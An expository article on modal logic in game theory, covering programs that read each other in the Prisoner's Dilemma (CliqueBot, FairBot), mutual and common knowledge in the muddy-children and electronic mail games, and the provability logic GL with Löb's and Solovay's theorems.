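# Modal logic for reasoning about what players can prove and know about each other in games

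## What does it mean for one player to prove something about another?

Modal logic is ordinary logic plus operators that qualify a whole sentence, such as "necessarily", "player 1 knows that" or "there is a proof that". It has two uses in game theory. One is to describe what players know about each other, including what they know about each other's knowledge. The other is to predict what computer programs will do when each program's move depends on what it can prove about the other. The second use raises the question of whether modal logic adds anything to searching for proofs and checking them directly.

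### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual test case is a very small game. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of its kind at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players, Row and Column, each choose once to cooperate (C) or to defect (D), and neither sees the other's choice first. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the following payoffs, with Row's number first:

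| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection dominates cooperation, meaning that it pays Row more whatever Column does. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. The exact numbers don't matter. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) write the payoffs as T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector, and require only that T > R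 > P > S.

The dominance argument assumes that Column's choice stays fixed while Row's varies. That is hard to deny for two people in separate rooms, but Anatol Rapoport outlined a way to do so in 1966. He suggested that two fully rational players in the same position will reason alike and make the same choice. Only the outcomes (C, C) and (D, D) are then possible, and Row should prefer the first. Howard called this "clearly an unusual argument" and chose not to take up the questions it raises about free will and backwards causation. He replaced the people with computer programs and let each program read the other. He credited the idea to K. G. Binmore, who had proposed games between players with their own code numbers on their foreheads.

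### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program. Each program takes the text of the other as input and outputs an action, and the players receive the payoffs in the table for those actions. X(Y) denotes the action that program X outputs after reading program Y. If Row submits X and Column submits Y, the outcome is the pair (X(Y), Y(X)).

Both programs have to halt, or the game has no outcome. Howard's rules set a time limit. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) uses a small programming language without loops, in which every program halts.

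CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, regardless of what they read. If players could submit only these two programs, the program game would be equivalent to the original game. Tennenholtz called a choice of programs a program equilibrium when no player gains by being the only one to switch programs. A pair of DefectBots is a program equilibrium, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one.

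Consider a program that compares its opponent's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. The economist Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished article of 1984, Howard found it independently, and Tennenholtz reproduced it in 2004. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gave it its current name, CliqueBot. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If Row switches to any other program, even one that differs by a single character, Column's CliqueBot defects and Row gets at most 1. The same is true for Column, so neither player gains by switching, and mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium of a game played only once. Row's dominance argument fails here because Column's action now depends on what Row submits.

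Howard illustrated the advantage with an imaginary tournament of five DefectBots and five CliqueBots, in which each program plays every other once. A DefectBot gets 1 point from mutual defection in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A CliqueBot gets 2 points against each of the four other CliqueBots and 1 against each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13.

Tennenholtz showed that the trick works far beyond this game. Suppose some combination of strategies, possibly random, gives each player at least the payoff that the others could hold that player down to. Then some program equilibrium yields exactly those payoffs. Every player submits the same text, which plays its assigned part if all the texts match and otherwise punishes the player whose text differs. Cooperative equilibria are therefore easy to construct once programs can read each other. It is harder to find programs that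 cooperate without their programmers having agreed on a text beforehand.

CliqueBot does badly on that count, as Howard himself noticed. Adding a few spaces to one line, and adjusting the program's stored copy of that line to match, produces a second self-recognising program that defects against the first. Changing a comment has the same effect. Howard wrote his version in BASIC, while McAfee's was a formula of recursion theory. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* that the two would have defected against each other, each receiving a payoff of 1, even though Howard and McAfee both meant their programs to cooperate with their own kind.

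Some proposals partly solve this problem. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that programs could differ in everything else. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners’ Dilemma*, extended recognition from exact copies to similar programs. One could also give the program a list of acceptable partners. Barasz and colleagues object that whoever draws up the list then does all the relevant reasoning outside the program. Someone still has to foresee each partner. Row's payoff depends on what Column's program does, and the program's text matters only as evidence of that.

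The direct way to learn what a program does is to run it. Suppose programs A and B each follow the rule "run the opponent on my text, then copy its action". Such a program cooperates against CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, which looks sensible. But when A plays B, A runs B on A's text, which runs A on B's text, and so on, so no call ever returns an action. Howard's time limit was meant to rule out this regress. A limit forces both programs to output something, but neither can use it to determine what the other would have done.

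### Proofs, code numbers and self-reference

One can often know what a program will do without running it. DefectBot's text contains a single instruction, to output D, so one can prove that it defects against all of its infinitely many possible opponents. A program that reasons this way needs a precise notion of proof.

A formal theory consists of a fixed language, a list of axioms and a list of rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof in the theory is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. The last sentence is the theorem. A proof can be checked mechanically by testing each line in turn. The simplest way to find a proof is to go through all strings of characters up to some length in alphabetical order and run a proof checker on each one. The programs in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*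 (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) use this method. It is too slow to be practical, but it will find a proof if one exists within that length.

Most of this literature uses the theory Peano Arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms describe the natural numbers under addition and multiplication and include the principle of induction. PA can also express claims about programs, because Kurt Gödel's coding turns any text into a number. Each symbol is assigned a number (of three digits, say), and the digits are written in a row to form one large number. A program then has a code number, and so does a step-by-step record of its run. "X outputs C on reading Y" becomes the arithmetical claim that some number codes a run of X on Y that ends in C. Critch and colleagues stress that this works for any programming language, so the players needn't write in the same one.

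Proofs are texts too, and they get code numbers in the same way. So there is an arithmetical sentence stating that some number codes a PA proof of p. This sentence is usually written □p and read as "there is a proof of p". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes □p from the remark that PA proves p. We make that remark about PA from outside it, whereas □p is a sentence of arithmetic that can itself appear as a line in a PA proof.

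A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency. If PA is consistent, then adding the false axiom that PA is inconsistent produces a theory that is still consistent but unsound. A player who acts on proofs needs a sound theory, because an unsound one might prove that the opponent will cooperate when the opponent will in fact defect.

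Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). This limits what PA can prove about even a very simple program such as DefectBot. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects against any given X, but it cannot prove that there is no PA proof that DefectBot cooperates with X. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so proving that even one sentence has no PA proof would prove that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do. PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, immediately proves that there is no such proof. Barasz and colleagues call the distinction "essential", and some of their programs use both theories for this reason.

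A program that works out what its opponent will do against it has to refer to its own text, and so does CliqueBot. A text can't contain a complete copy of itself and anything more, so Howard wrote a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and continues with that passage in quotation marks. The quotation doesn't have to contain a further quotation, because the program can rebuild the second half from the first. His BASIC version has 37 lines: eighteen instructions, the same eighteen as data, and END.

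Programmers call this quining. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that programs can always do this, and the diagonal lemma gives the corresponding result for sentences of arithmetic. For any property of numbers that the language of PA can express, the lemma provides a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "my own code number has this property". The method is again mechanical and involves putting a code number into the blank in a formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that this substitution corresponds exactly to an arithmetical operation on the codes.

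### FairBot

With these tools one can write a program that attends to what its opponent does and ignores how its author spelled it. FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. In symbols, for any opponent X:

FairBot(X) = C if and only if □(X(FairBot) = C).

Taken literally, this requires an unlimited search, and a real program that found no proof would search forever. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore let their programs consult an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether a given sentence has a proof. This unlimited version is easier to reason about, but Critch and colleagues limit the search to proofs of at most k characters and call the resulting program DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

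Against CooperateBot, FairBot finds a short proof that its opponent cooperates, so it cooperates too. Against DefectBot, no such proof exists if PA is sound, so FairBot defects. More generally, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. This is because FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and what PA proves is true. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, but FairBot, unlike CliqueBot, can cooperate with programs whose text is nothing like its own.

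It is much less clear what happens when FairBot plays FairBot, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the program's definition. If both cooperate, a proof of cooperation exists and each program has found it. If both defect, no such proof exists and both searches have failed. Defection may seem more likely because the regress seems to have returned. A proof that one FairBot cooperates would apparently have to show that it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so on. Duclaux and colleagues remark that no proof of limited length could contain such a chain.

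When programs run each other, the computation never ends and there is no fact about what it would have output. But a proof is a finite list of sentences, and a list with the right last line either exists or doesn't. The match between two FairBots therefore has a definite outcome, which can be found using Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about sentences that follow from their own provability.

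## What do mutual and common knowledge achieve in a game?

Two people in separate rooms can't read each other's reasoning the way FairBot reads its opponent's program, but each may know that the other is rational, and may know that the other knows the same about them. Epistemic logic, the modal logic of knowledge, is used to work out what follows from this. In some games, what rational players do depends heavily on how many levels of such knowledge they have, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma no number of levels leads them to cooperate.

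### Worlds and the knowledge operator

Epistemic logic has an operator K_i for each player i, and K_i p means "player i knows that p". A possible world is a complete description of how things might be. At each world, a player regards as possible the worlds that fit the player's information. K_i p is true at a world if p is true at every world that i regards as possible there. A Kripke model consists of a set of worlds and, for each player, a relation that links each world to the worlds the player regards as possible there.

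Suppose Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. There are four worlds: both are muddy, only Alice is, only Bob is, or neither is. Alice sees mud on Bob, so she regards as possible the world where both are muddy and the world where only Bob is. Bob is muddy in both worlds, so Alice knows that he is. She is muddy in only one, so she doesn't know whether she is.

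The usual logic for K_i is S5, which has three characteristic laws:

- K_i p → p. What a player knows is true.
- K_i p → K_i K_i p. A player who knows something knows that they know it.
- ¬K_i p → K_i ¬K_i p. A player who doesn't know something knows that they don't.

S5 players also know every logical truth, and they know q whenever they know both p and "if p, then q". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), these laws hold exactly when each player's information divides the worlds into separate groups of worlds that the player can't tell apart. One of Alice's groups contains "both" and "only Bob", and the other contains "only Alice" and "neither". Dropping the law that what a player knows is true gives a logic of belief.

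### From mutual to common knowledge

Mutual knowledge of p, written E p, means that everyone knows p. It does not specify what anyone knows about anyone else's knowledge. E²p means that everyone knows that everyone knows p, and E³p and higher levels continue the pattern. Common knowledge of p, written CK p, is the infinite conjunction of E p, E²p, E³p and so on.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses the muddy foreheads to show that the levels differ. Let m be the claim that at least one forehead is muddy. Alice and Bob each see mud on the other's forehead, so E m is true. But Alice thinks perhaps only Bob is muddy. In that case Bob would see a clean forehead and think perhaps nobody is muddy. So Alice doesn't know that Bob knows m, and E²m is false.

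Now their father announces m to both of them and repeatedly asks whether either can prove that they are muddy. Both say no the first time. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, concluded that he was the muddy one, and said yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons in the same way, and both say yes the second time. The father told them something they already knew, but he made it common knowledge. Halpern and Moses point out that telling each child privately would not have helped. With k muddy children, E^k m is enough for them to work out the answer, but E^(k−1) m isn't.

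An endless conjunction is awkward, because formulas are finite and so are people. The alternative is to define common knowledge as a fixed point, a statement equivalent to a condition that mentions the statement itself:

CK p if and only if E(p and CK p).

A contradiction also satisfies this equation, since nobody can know a contradiction. The definition must therefore specify the greatest fixed point, the solution that is true at the most worlds. Jäger, in *Modal Fixed Point Logics*, describes how to reach a greatest fixed point by starting with all the worlds and applying the condition repeatedly. Here the first application leaves the worlds where E p is true, the next leaves those where E p and E²p are true, and so on, so the two definitions agree in a Kripke model. Barwise, in *Three views of common knowledge*, argues that they are not equivalent in general and that the fixed point is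 the better analysis of the ordinary notion.

The fixed point also makes common knowledge provable in finitely many steps. If some statement q implies E(p and q), then q implies CK p. For example, if q is "the father has announced m in front of everyone", then whenever q is true, everyone knows both q and m, so m is common knowledge. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis similarly derived the whole hierarchy from a single public fact. He took its higher levels to be things people have reason to believe, whether or not they ever think of them.

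### When no finite level is enough

The muddy children need only finitely many levels. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, devised a game in which every finite level falls short. Row and Column each choose A or B. They are playing either the A-game, in which they should both choose A, or the B-game, in which they should both choose B. The dissertation *Uncommon Knowledge* sets out the payoffs in general form, and the following numbers are one case:

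| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 1, 1 in the A-game; 0, 0 in the B-game | 0, −2 |
| **Row plays B** | −2, 0 | 0, 0 in the A-game; 1, 1 in the B-game |

B is the risky action, because a player who chooses it alone loses 2. The A-game has probability 0.6 and the B-game 0.4, and only Row learns which one they are playing. In the B-game, Row's computer sends Column's computer a message. Each computer automatically answers every message it receives, but each message has a 0.1 probability of getting lost. The exchange stops when a message is lost, which eventually happens. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent and received, and chooses an action.

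Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge. After the first message, both players know they are in the B-game. After the reply, both know that they both know this, and so on. Yet in the only Nash equilibrium in which Row plays A in the A-game, both players choose A no matter how many messages have arrived.

If Column has received no message, either the game is the A-game (probability 0.6), or it is the B-game and the first message was lost (0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04). The A-game is therefore about 94% likely, and Row plays A in it, so Column plays A.

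If Row has sent one message and had no reply, either the message got lost (probability 0.1) or it arrived and the reply got lost (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). So the chance that Column received nothing, and will play A, is 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. Playing B gives Row an expected payoff of at best 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 2, or about −0.58. Playing A gives 0, so Row plays A.

If Column has received one message and hears nothing after replying, Column faces the same odds about whether the reply arrived. Row plays A if it didn't, as just shown, so Column plays A too. The same argument applies to every number of messages. But if the B-game were common knowledge, both players choosing B would be an equilibrium with a payoff of 1 for each.

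Rubinstein's game is related to an older puzzle in which two generals will win only if they attack together, but can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. Halpern and Moses proved that no finite level of knowledge is enough to guarantee a joint attack, and that unreliable messages can't produce common knowledge. In *Faulty Communication*, Morris (2000) found that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

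People can coordinate without common knowledge. A general has good reason to attack if he is confident enough that the other will, whatever either knows about the other's knowledge. *Uncommon Knowledge* illustrates how odd it would be to insist on common knowledge by imagining the generals telling their king that they stayed in camp because only seventeen messages had got through. In experiments, people often do coordinate on B in the electronic mail game, though less often than after a public announcement. The dissertation's explanation is that people reason only a few levels deep and expect the same of others.

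Rubinstein's result also depends on the exchange having no fixed end. Suppose both players know that the exchange stops after Column's first reply, and that Row will play B if the reply arrives. After receiving Row's message, Column expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 from B and 0 from A. Both can now play B in equilibrium, although Column never learns whether the reply arrived. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) instead achieves coordination through a mediator who informs both players. If messages fail rarely enough, mutual knowledge of the game suffices for coordination.

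### What players must know to be in equilibrium

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) showed that Nash equilibrium usually requires much less than common knowledge, which many economists had assumed was necessary. In the paper, a player knows something if they give it probability 1, and is rational if their action maximises their expected payoff given their beliefs.

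If each player is rational and knows their own payoffs and what the others will do, their actions form a Nash equilibrium, because each action is a best reply to what the others actually do. This holds even if no player knows that the others are rational.

However, players are often unsure what the others will do. Row's conjecture is the set of probabilities that Row gives to Column's possible actions, and Column has a conjecture about Row. With two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players' payoffs, rationality and conjectures are mutual knowledge. This equilibrium is in mixed strategies, but the probabilities represent each player's uncertainty about the other, so neither player needs to randomize.

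Column knows that Row is rational, and knows Row's payoffs and conjecture. So any action that Column thinks Row might choose must be a best reply to Row's conjecture. In the same way, any action that Row thinks Column might choose is a best reply to Column's conjecture. These two conditions are enough for the conjectures to form an equilibrium, and the argument uses only one level of knowledge.

With three or more players, the payoffs and the players' rationality still need only be mutual knowledge, but Aumann and Brandenburger add two conditions. The conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have different information. Otherwise, two players might disagree about what a third will do, or a player might think that the other players' actions are correlated, whereas a Nash equilibrium treats them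 as independent.

One of their examples shows how correlation can lead a player away from Nash equilibrium. Row and Column each show heads or tails. Row wins 1 if the coins match, and Column wins 1 if they don't. A third player, Matt, can take 2 for certain or bet on a match, which pays him 3 if he is right and 0 otherwise. In the only Nash equilibrium, each coin is equally likely to show either side, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the 2. But suppose Matt has private information that makes a match three times as likely as a mismatch. The bet is now worth 0.75 × 3 = 2.25, so he bets.

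Row and Column can both know that Matt holds this view while each gives the other's coin even odds. Everyone then knows everyone's conjectures, the players agree about each coin separately, and their rationality is common knowledge, but their conjectures still don't form an equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger say that similar examples exist for any finite level of mutual knowledge.

Common knowledge of the conjectures, together with a common prior, rules such cases out. Row's conjecture about the other two must then be the same whichever action Row takes, so under the common prior Row's action carries no information about theirs. This holds for every player, so all their actions are independent. By the same reasoning, the other players' conjectures about each player agree. If we assume agreement and independence directly, mutual knowledge is again enough and a common prior is unnecessary.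 *Uncommon Knowledge* reports that later work has further weakened the requirement of common belief.

### Rational players in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players need no knowledge of each other to reach the equilibrium. Because defection dominates cooperation, a rational Row defects whatever Row believes about Column. Common knowledge of rationality only adds that both players can predict the outcome.

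Knowledge of rationality can even prevent cooperation. Suppose Row moves first and Column sees Row's move. If Row expected Column to copy it, Row would cooperate and get 2 instead of 1. But if Row knows that Column is rational, Row knows that Column would respond to cooperation by defecting, to get 3 instead of 2. So Row defects. David Hume described this problem in 1740 with two farmers who need each other's help at different harvest times, but neither helps. The argument requires more levels of knowledge when the game has more moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a four-move game called the Centipede, where this kind of argument uses second-order mutual knowledge of rationality.

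### Superrationality

Rapoport suggested that rational players will choose alike and should therefore both cooperate, which seems to offer a way out of mutual defection. Douglas Hofstadter took up the idea in the 1980s and named it superrationality.

If the players will choose alike, we can model the game with just two worlds, (C, C) and (D, D). Since they choose alike at both worlds, it is common knowledge that they do. Each player also knows their own action, so at (C, C) Row knows that Column is cooperating. Aumann and Brandenburger's definition of rationality compares Row's actions while holding Row's conjecture about Column fixed. Against a cooperator, Row would get 3 by defecting and gets 2 by cooperating, so Row isn't rational at (C, C). At (D, D), Row knows that Column is defecting, and defecting is the best reply. So if both players are rational, the world is (D, D), where both defect.

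Superrationality also requires that if Row defected, Column would defect because of it, or at least along with it. Knowing that Column is rational doesn't establish this. Two pupils who can both add will write the same answer to 17 + 25, but if one of them wrote 43 instead, the other's answer would stay the same. The operator K_i can't express this claim either, because it covers only what is true at the worlds Row regards as possible, not what Column would have done if Row had acted differently. Aumann and Brandenburger similarly say that their own models describe what happens, not why it happens or what should happen.

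A defender of superrationality can reply that Row should treat Row's own choice as evidence about Column's. Let r be the probability that the two choose alike, whichever action Row takes. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2r and defecting has 3(1 − r) + r = 3 − 2r, so cooperating is better if r is above 3/4. People who think a choice should be judged by what it causes will reject this argument, because Row's choice doesn't cause Column's. Common knowledge of rationality doesn't settle that disagreement. Program games avoid it, because there Column's action depends on the program Row submits.

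### Do real players reason like this?

Players modeled in S5 are logically omniscient, meaning they know every consequence of what they know. If q follows from p, then q is true at every world where p is true, so anyone who knows p also knows q. A player who knew the rules of chess would therefore know whether White can force a win.

Tautologies are also common knowledge in these models. A tautology is true at every world, so every player knows it at every world. That fact is also true at every world, so every player knows it too, and so on for every level of knowledge.

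Robert Stalnaker has defended the idea that people have infinitely many beliefs of this kind. Most people tacitly believe that no human weighs more than 2,001 pounds, or 2,002, and so on, without having thought about any of these numbers. On his view, to believe something is to rule out the possibilities in which it is false, and infinitely repeated beliefs are simpler to represent than beliefs that stop at the seventh level. *Uncommon Knowledge* questions whether this makes them easier to have, since someone may leave open countless possibilities for the exact number of stars without ever having represented most of them.

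One can also defend logical omniscience as an idealisation, like treating planets as points in physics. This seems reasonable as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on the idealisation itself. *Uncommon Knowledge* argues that the standard conclusion about the two generals does depend on it. Standard models assume at every world that each general attacks only if he believes the other will. This makes the rule common belief, which implies that the generals never attack together without common belief that they are attacking. If they believe the rule to any finite level but not commonly, they can attack together without that common belief. The same is true if they lack common belief in each other's omniscience, even when both are omniscient.

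The third law of S5 fails for someone who has never thought of a possibility, because they don't know that it is the case and don't know that they don't know. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argued in 1998 that standard models couldn't represent this kind of unawareness even without the law. A chapter of *Uncommon Knowledge* written with Peter Fritz argues in response that they can, if one imposes the assumptions about knowledge only at the actual world.

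A model can drop logical omniscience by listing the propositions that a player believes at each world, without requiring the list to include their consequences. These "neighbourhood" models still treat two sentences as the same proposition if they are true at exactly the same worlds, so a player who believes one tautology believes them all. But a program such as DUPOC(k) can easily miss a tautology, because it acts on a sentence only after finding a proof of it.

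## How does provability logic work, and how does it differ from a logic of knowledge?

FairBot acts on whether a proof exists. Philosophers can dispute whether knowledge obeys the laws of S5, but whether PA proves a given sentence is a question of arithmetic, so logicians could work out the laws of □ instead of choosing them. These laws make up the modal logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb. GL shares some laws with S5 but leads to a different conclusion when two players each wait for assurance that the other will cooperate.

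### The axioms and rules of GL

A formula of GL contains letters such as p and q, the usual connectives, □, and the symbols ⊤ for a fixed truth (say 0 = 0) and ⊥ for a fixed falsehood (say 0 = 1). It becomes a claim about PA when we replace each letter with a sentence of arithmetic and read □ as "PA proves". For example, □⊥ means that PA proves 0 = 1, i.e. that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent.

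Besides the tautologies of ordinary logic, GL has two rules and two axioms:

- **Modus ponens.** From p and p → q, infer q. PA has the same rule.
- **Necessitation.** If p is a theorem, so is □p. PA is strong enough to carry out any mechanical check of a proof, so whenever PA proves p, it also proves that p has a proof.
- **Distribution.** □(p → q) → (□p → □q). Given a proof of "if p, then q" and a proof of p, one can write them one after the other and add the line q.
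- **Löb's axiom.** □(□p → p) → □p. If PA proves that p follows from p's own provability, then PA proves p.

Necessitation applies only to theorems, so it doesn't justify the axiom p → □p. That axiom would mean that every truth has a proof in PA, but PA is consistent and can't prove that it is.

Another law, □p → □□p, follows from these. It means that if p has a proof, then PA proves that p has a proof. To derive it, let q stand for "p and □p". Since q implies p, □q implies □p. So if p and □q are both true, q is true, which makes p → (□q → q) a theorem. Necessitation and distribution turn that into □p → □(□q → q), and Löb's axiom then gives □p → □q. Since q also implies □p, □q implies □□p, and therefore □p implies □□p.

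### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence h is provable in PA if PA proves it equivalent to □h, its own provability. Gödel had already shown that a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability is true and has no proof. Henkin's sentence seems as if it could be either true and provable or false and unprovable. Löb showed that, for any sentence p, if PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p. Since PA proves □h → h, it also proves h.

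The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* uses an auxiliary sentence s. The diagonal lemma provides an s that PA proves equivalent to □s → p, or "if I am provable, then p". Suppose PA proves □p → p. Then each of the following lines is a theorem of PA:

1. □p → p. This is the assumption.
2. s ↔ (□s → p), by the diagonal lemma.
3. □(s → (□s → p)), by **necessitation** from one half of line 2.
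4. □s → □(□s → p), by **distribution** from line 3.
5. □s → (□□s → □p), by **distribution** on the right-hand side of line 4.
6. □s → □□s, by the law **□p → □□p** with s in place of p.
7. □s → □p, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □s → p, from lines 7 and 1.
9. s, from lines 8 and 2.
10. □s, by **necessitation** from line 9.
11. p, from lines 8 and 10.

Line 6 has to rest on the fact that PA can verify in general that correct proofs pass the check. The earlier derivation of □p → □□p used Löb's axiom, so relying on it here would be circular.

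The assumption comes in only at line 8. If PA is sound, □p → p is true for every p, but PA proves it only when it also proves p, in which case the implication is trivial.

Löb's axiom is Löb's theorem stated inside PA, and we can derive it by applying the theorem to the axiom itself. Let r be the sentence □(□p → p) → □p. By Löb's theorem, PA proves r if it proves □r → r. To prove □r → r, assume □r and □(□p → p), and derive □p. The second assumption gives □□(□p → p) by the law □p → □□p. From this and □r, distribution gives □□p. Distribution applied to □(□p → p) gives □□p → □p, so □p follows.

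Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where p is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA. If PA proved this sentence, then by Löb's theorem it would prove ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove that it is. PA proves this fact about itself, since putting ⊥ into Löb's axiom gives □¬□⊥ → □⊥.

### Solovay's theorem

Every theorem of GL becomes a theorem of PA, whatever sentences of arithmetic replace its letters. This is fairly easy to show because PA proves every arithmetical instance of GL's axioms and is closed under its rules. In 1976, Robert Solovay proved the converse, which is much harder. If PA proves every arithmetical instance of a formula, then GL proves the formula. So GL contains all the general laws of provability in PA that its language can express.

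This lets us establish facts about PA by calculating in GL. A program can decide whether a formula is a theorem of GL, although no program can decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether PA proves it. Conversely, *A primer on provability logic* recommends showing that a formula is a theorem of GL by arguing that PA proves all its instances, so there is no need to memorise the axioms.

If GL doesn't prove a formula, then by Solovay's theorem there is at least one arithmetical reading of it that PA doesn't prove, though PA may prove others. For example, GL doesn't prove □p ∨ □¬p, so there must be some sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes. PA still decides other sentences, such as 0 = 0, which it proves. A formula without letters such as p has only one arithmetical reading, so PA proves that reading if and only if GL proves the formula.

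According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, de Jongh and others showed in 1991 that the theorem also holds for many theories weaker than PA. Such a theory needs only a restricted form of induction and the fact that 2^x exists for every x, and it must not prove false existence claims of a simple kind. The drawback is that GL can't distinguish these theories from each other.

GL can still express what PA+1 proves. PA+1 proves p if and only if PA proves that PA's consistency implies p, so "PA+1 proves p" becomes □(¬□⊥ → p). With this translation, Barasz and colleagues need only one kind of box to describe a program that searches for proofs in both theories.

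GL cannot express "for every program", so it cannot express a condition such as "my opponent is unexploitable", which quantifies over all programs. Barasz and colleagues left programs that use such conditions as an open problem. Adding quantifiers over numbers would help, but Vardanyan proved in 1986 that no reasonable list of axioms captures the laws of provability with quantifiers.

### Kripke models for provability

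GL has Kripke models in which □p is true at a world if p is true at every world it sees, just as with K_i. But GL has different rules for which worlds see which. If one world sees a second and the second sees a third, the first must see the third. There must also be no endless chain of worlds, each seeing the next, so no world can see itself, because repeating that world would make an endless chain.

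Löb's axiom rules out endless chains of worlds. Suppose a world w sees only itself, and p is false there. Then □p is false at w, so □p → p is true at w. Since w is the only world that w sees, □(□p → p) is also true at w. But □p is false, so the axiom fails. The axiom fails in the same way on any endless chain if p is false at every world on it and true everywhere else.

Because there are no endless chains, every path eventually reaches a world that sees nothing. At such a world, □p is true for every p, because it sees no world where p is false. Even □⊥ is true there, although ⊥ is false at every world. A world like this corresponds to the consistent but unsound theory formed by adding to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent.

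Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that any formula true at every world of every such model is a theorem of GL, and that checking the finite models is enough. For example, □p ∨ □¬p is not a theorem, because it is false at a world that sees two others, one where p is true and one where p is false.

### Calculating along a chain

Formulas without letters need only one model, whose worlds are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each world sees all the smaller numbers, so world 0 sees nothing, world 1 sees 0, and world 2 sees 0 and 1. □A is true at world n exactly when A is true at every world below n.

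| Formula | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | From then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊥ | false | false | false | false | false |
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true | true |
| □¬□⊥ | true | false | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ → □⊥ | true | false | true | true | true |

One chain is enough because, in any finite model, the value of a formula without letters at a world depends only on the length of the longest path starting there. A world whose longest path has n steps leads to worlds with longest paths of 0, 1, and so on up to n − 1 steps, and to no others, so every formula without letters has the same value there as at world n on the chain.

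A formula without letters is a theorem of GL if it is true at every world on the chain. None of the formulas in the table is a theorem. But □⊥ and □¬□⊥ have the same value at every world, so GL proves them equivalent. This means PA proves that "PA is inconsistent" is equivalent to "PA proves its own consistency".

Programs act on what is true about proofs, so we also need to know which formulas are true when read as arithmetic, whether or not PA proves them. A formula's truth value is the one it eventually settles on along the chain. For instance, ¬□⊥ is false at world 0, so PA doesn't prove it, but it is true from world 1 on, and PA is in fact consistent. The formula in the last row, which means that if PA proves its own inconsistency then it is inconsistent, is also true but unprovable in PA.

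This follows from a normal form theorem that Bou and Joosten (2011) cite from George Boolos in *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard*. GL proves that every formula without letters is equivalent to some combination of formulas □ⁿ⊥, using only "and", "or" and "not". Here □ⁿ⊥ means ⊥ with n boxes in front. If PA is sound, all the formulas □ⁿ⊥ are false as claims about arithmetic. □⊥ is false because PA doesn't prove ⊥, □□⊥ is false because PA doesn't prove the false sentence □⊥, and so on. On the chain, □ⁿ⊥ is false from world n on. So at every world beyond the largest n in the combination, each □ⁿ⊥ in it has the same truth value as in arithmetic, and so does the whole formula.

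We can stop calculating at world m, where m is the number of different boxed parts in the formula, because the formula has its final value by then. Each boxed part is true at world 0, and once it becomes false it stays false, because later worlds see everything that earlier ones do. If no boxed part changes between one world and the next, nothing changes after that, so there can be at most m steps before the values settle.

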